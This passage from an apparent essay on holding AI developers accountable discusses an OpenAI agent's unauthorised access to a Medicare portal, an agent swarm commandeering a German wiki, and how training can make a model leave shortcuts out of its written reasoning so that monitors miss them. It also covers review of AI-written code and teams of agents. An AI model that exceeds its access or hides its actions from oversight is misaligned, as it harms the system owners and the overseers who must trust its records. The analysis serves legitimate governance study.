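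OpenAI's account remained unsettled despite the extra time. In the email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys that open other systems), but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have found evidence of this later or used the word "credentials" differently. Either way, the company whose conduct was in question had written the summary of the logs that Services Australia received. OpenAI offered to supply supporting evidence, which an agency in this position should probably request before relying on the summary.

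OpenAI's review also found that its agents had taken configuration files and survey statistics from a reporting system used by Victoria's health department. It is unclear whether the agents should have been able to get this information, because that depends on the Victorian agency's access policies. Even with complete logs from OpenAI, an investigator would need the agency's records to decide whether this was a breach.

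OpenAI reported the Medicare breach itself, but it was less open about an incident earlier in the year, when a swarm of its agents took over a communally edited German website and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed that incident only after journalists had reported it, and then acknowledged that such incidents need more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured the employees, but this denial does not cover pressure from anyone else. OpenAI held the records of both incidents, and outsiders learned of the German one because employees talked to a reporter.

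There are so many records that even the developer has difficulty finding the important ones. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and testing runs. A person who spent one minute on each of a billion runs would need more than 9,000 working years. Random checks are also unlikely to find rare events. If agents had broken into a system in a thousand of those billion runs, a team that read 100,000 runs at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one break-in.

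OpenAI therefore uses its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. This shows that the Medicare breach was not an isolated event, but the incident rate cannot be reliably estimated from it, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents the search has missed. Anthropic told the same committee that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its own models and found none. The committee could not independently check that either.

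### What happened to OpenAI

*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken far too long and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response. The company tightened network restrictions, expanded its monitoring, and promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

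The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures for cyber incidents, which assumed a malicious attacker and did not suit an accident of this kind. This helps explain why news of the breach took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

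OpenAI had to explain itself to a parliamentary committee, and the committee's chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Bovens's definition also requires consequences, and these were much weaker. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review covered whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient, and the government evidently thought they were not. In November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report incidents quickly. Nobody had charged OpenAI by then, and Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

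One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop this. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended or predicted what the model did. The minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, said no company should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

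This is a legislator's reply to the argument that learning machines leave a responsibility gap. Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to enter the portal, but people decided to run an experimental model with internet access and without its full safeguards. A court could ask who approved this, who was watching, and whether earlier runs had given any warning. Dated approvals and monitoring plans would be the main evidence of reasonable steps. The offence is still a suggestion, and the government does not expect to introduce its AI safety legislation until 2027.

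### Written reasoning as a record

An operating log can show which files an agent opened, but it may not show why. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator could look there for the agent's reasons. According to OpenAI's statement, the Medicare agent was still looking for the spending figure when it read the portal's source code. If this claim about the agent's purpose rests on its written reasoning, the claim's value depends on how closely that reasoning matched what produced the agent's behaviour.

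Training can break this match between a model's written reasoning and its actions. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, training strengthens whatever avoids the penalty. The model can avoid it by leaving the shortcut out of the text, even if it still takes the shortcut.

A model might take 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks before this training and mention 90 of them in its reasoning, then take 80 afterwards and mention 40. Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, but they would have fallen by a fifth, and hidden ones would have risen from 10 to 40. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether training has taught a model to evade monitoring.

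A tamper-evident log would be no protection, since it would preserve reasoning that was already misleading. Evidence of the penalty would be in the development records. An investigator who wants to rely on an agent's reasoning therefore needs to know whether training rewarded or penalized that reasoning in any way, and how often the developer found the model doing things it had not mentioned. Developers could record both without understanding how the model works. A developer could even apply such a penalty to make its transcripts look clean, and only someone with access to the training records would be likely to notice.

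The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

A record of the payment agent's reasoning might have helped explain how the bakery lost £48,000. If the agent had written that it took two flour suppliers with similar names to be one firm, the developer would have known what to fix. But it could equally have written that it was paying an invoice as usual, which would have told the bakery nothing. Losing this evidence harms prevention more than it harms the case against a careless developer. A court can judge the decision to leave total spending unlimited without knowing why the agent confused the suppliers, but if investigators cannot tell a simple mix-up from a model that is hiding its mistakes, they cannot tell whether a spending limit is enough.

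### Responsibility in teams of agents

Developers increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent might plan the work, several others carry it out and another check it. Like companies, these teams can have the problem of many hands. They may also have diffusion of responsibility, in which each member does less because others might act.

Adding agents can make a system less likely to check a risky step if each agent checks less often when the job is shared. Suppose that a single agent checks the step 60 per cent of the time, while three agents sharing the job each check it only 20 per cent of the time. If the three act independently, the chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, so the team is more likely than the single agent to miss a problem.

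The developer could respond by naming one agent as the safety lead. If that agent checked 60 per cent of the time, as it would alone, and the other two each still checked 20 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one check would rise to about 74 per cent. The developer would have to test whether its agents behave this way. But whoever sets up the team decides whether it has a safety lead, and can easily record that decision and the test results.

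However, if the safety lead is an AI agent, nobody can hold it to account. A company that blamed the agent for an accident would be using it as a shell company, in Bryson's term. A person must still answer for appointing the agent, for its instructions and for what it could veto.

Investigators also need a record of how work moved between agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, observe that organisations rarely specify who is accountable when agents delegate tasks to other agents, and warn that a series of authorised steps can add up to something nobody approved. They describe one scheme that records every delegation as a separate entry that others can verify cryptographically. Such a record could show that the planning agent told a second agent to fetch data without passing on the instruction to use only public sources, but it would not show whether anyone had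 checked the data. An investigator has to notice that this check is missing from everyone's records, as with the hospital and the model company that each left the medical tests to the other.

### When AI writes most of the code

The argument for judging developers by their conduct starts from the premise that people choose an AI system's data, training methods and tests. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so people no longer make some of those choices directly.

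Suppose an engineer tells an agent to remove low-quality text from a chatbot's training data. The agent writes a program that treats very short documents as low quality, so it deletes thousands of tables of safe doses for common medicines. A second agent reviews the program and reports, correctly, that it runs without errors. The engineer approves the program without reading it. Months later the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The missing tables may have contributed, but no person chose to remove them.

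Programmers have used compilers for decades, and nobody thinks this relieves them of responsibility, even though hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that compilers produce. But a compiler translates decisions the programmer has already made, while an agent given a vague instruction has to fill in the details itself. In this example, the harmful choice was one of those details.

Reading everything that agents write would solve the problem, but they write too much for people to read. Suppose agents propose 600 changes a day and six engineers have to approve them. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes and each engineer has five hours a day for it, together they can read 90. They must either approve the other 510 unread or delay the work. If they approve them unread, an auditor who counts signatures will find 600 approvals, each with a name and a date, and might wrongly conclude that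 the company had excellent human oversight.

An auditor could find the problem in the same records by checking the times, since nobody can read forty pages of code in thirty seconds. An auditor could also check how often engineers reject changes. A rejection rate near zero suggests that either the agents are very good or the engineers are reading very little. Blaming the engineer whose name is on a bad approval would repeat the pattern that Elish called a moral crumple zone. The manager who gave six people 600 changes a day to review made the more important decision, which may not appear in the version history.

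When agents write the code, explanations become less reliable, as approvals do. Bryson wanted developers to log who wrote each piece of code, when and why. Software can still log the agent's name and the time, but the reason may be only a note the agent wrote about its own work, and an investigator cannot assume that the note is accurate. A court cannot put the agent under oath. Lawyers can still question the engineer, as Selbst and Barocas hoped, but an engineer who never read the program can truthfully say that they don't know why it deleted short documents.

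Companies will probably have to use other models to review the code, because there are so many changes. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. If the writer leaves a fault in 10 per cent of changes and the reviewer independently misses 10 per cent of faults, only 1 per cent of changes go through with a fault. If the reviewer is a copy of the writer and misses all the same faults, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Real reviewers presumably fall between these extremes. The experiment in which one model passed its preference for owls to a closely related model through lists of numbers is a reason not to assume that two versions of the same model make independent mistakes.

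A developer can measure how often the reviewing model misses faults by planting 200 known faults among the changes and counting how many it finds. If the model found 170, the developer would know that it misses about 15 per cent of faults of that kind. In a month when 50 of 5,000 changes contained such faults, seven or eight would get through. This test would be useful evidence of due diligence, but it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. For example, a reviewer that looked only for code that fails to run would have approved the program that deleted the dosage tables.

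### Answering for what people delegate

Defenders of developer accountability can reply that people still decide what to delegate and what to release. Bryson remarks that automating part of the design process does not make the product undesigned, and Himmelreich argues that control over a risk is enough for responsibility. Both points apply here. The engineer did not choose to delete the dosage tables, but somebody decided that agents could change the training data, that another agent's review was sufficient, and that the chatbot was ready for the public without being tested on doses.

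This reply is sound, but it changes what a forum can ask about. A court may no longer get a reason for a particular design choice, only a reason to trust the process that produced it. A manager who answers for the work of a large department is in a similar position, except that the manager can ask employees what they did and dismiss them for lying, and employees know this.

The reply also requires records that ordinary development tools do not produce by themselves:

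| What people decide | What they would need to record | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks and tools to give to agents | The person who approved it, the limits on the agent's access, and any safeguards they switched off | Compare the limits with what the agent's logs show it doing |
| Which changes a person must read | A rule based on risk, with reading times and rejections | Look for approvals that came too fast |
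| Which model reviews the work | Its version, its instructions, its relation to the author model, and its score on planted faults | Plant new faults and repeat the test |
| Who watches the agents | A named person, and the time between each incident and the moment someone noticed it | Search old logs for incidents that nobody reported |
| Whether to release the model | The evidence that people examined themselves, the evidence that an AI summarised, and any objections | Question the person who signed |

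A risk-based rule would have made a difference in the chatbot case. A company cannot read 600 changes a day, but it might be able to read every change that removes medical training data, if it can identify those changes without relying on the agent's description of them. In the Medicare agent's case, a record of who was watching would have shown that 54 days passed between the breach and the company's first note of it.

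The reply is weakest when agents prepare the evidence for decisions that people still make. Agents might write the safety tests, run them, grade the answers and summarize the results on a page for the chief executive to sign. The signature shows who accepted the risk, and under Bryson's stricter rule, a chief executive who could not tell whether the page was accurate should not have signed it. But if the forum can learn only that the chief executive believed the summary, it learns little about whether the company took care.

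A developer could reduce this dependence with little work by having people read a random sample of the raw results. If staff read 300 test conversations and found that the AI had marked every one correctly, they could be 95 per cent confident that it was wrong about no more than roughly one in a hundred. That would be good evidence for a claim about the chatbot's usual answers on medicines, but almost no evidence that an agent had never broken into a government website, because a sample of 300 from billions of runs would almost certainly miss a break-in.
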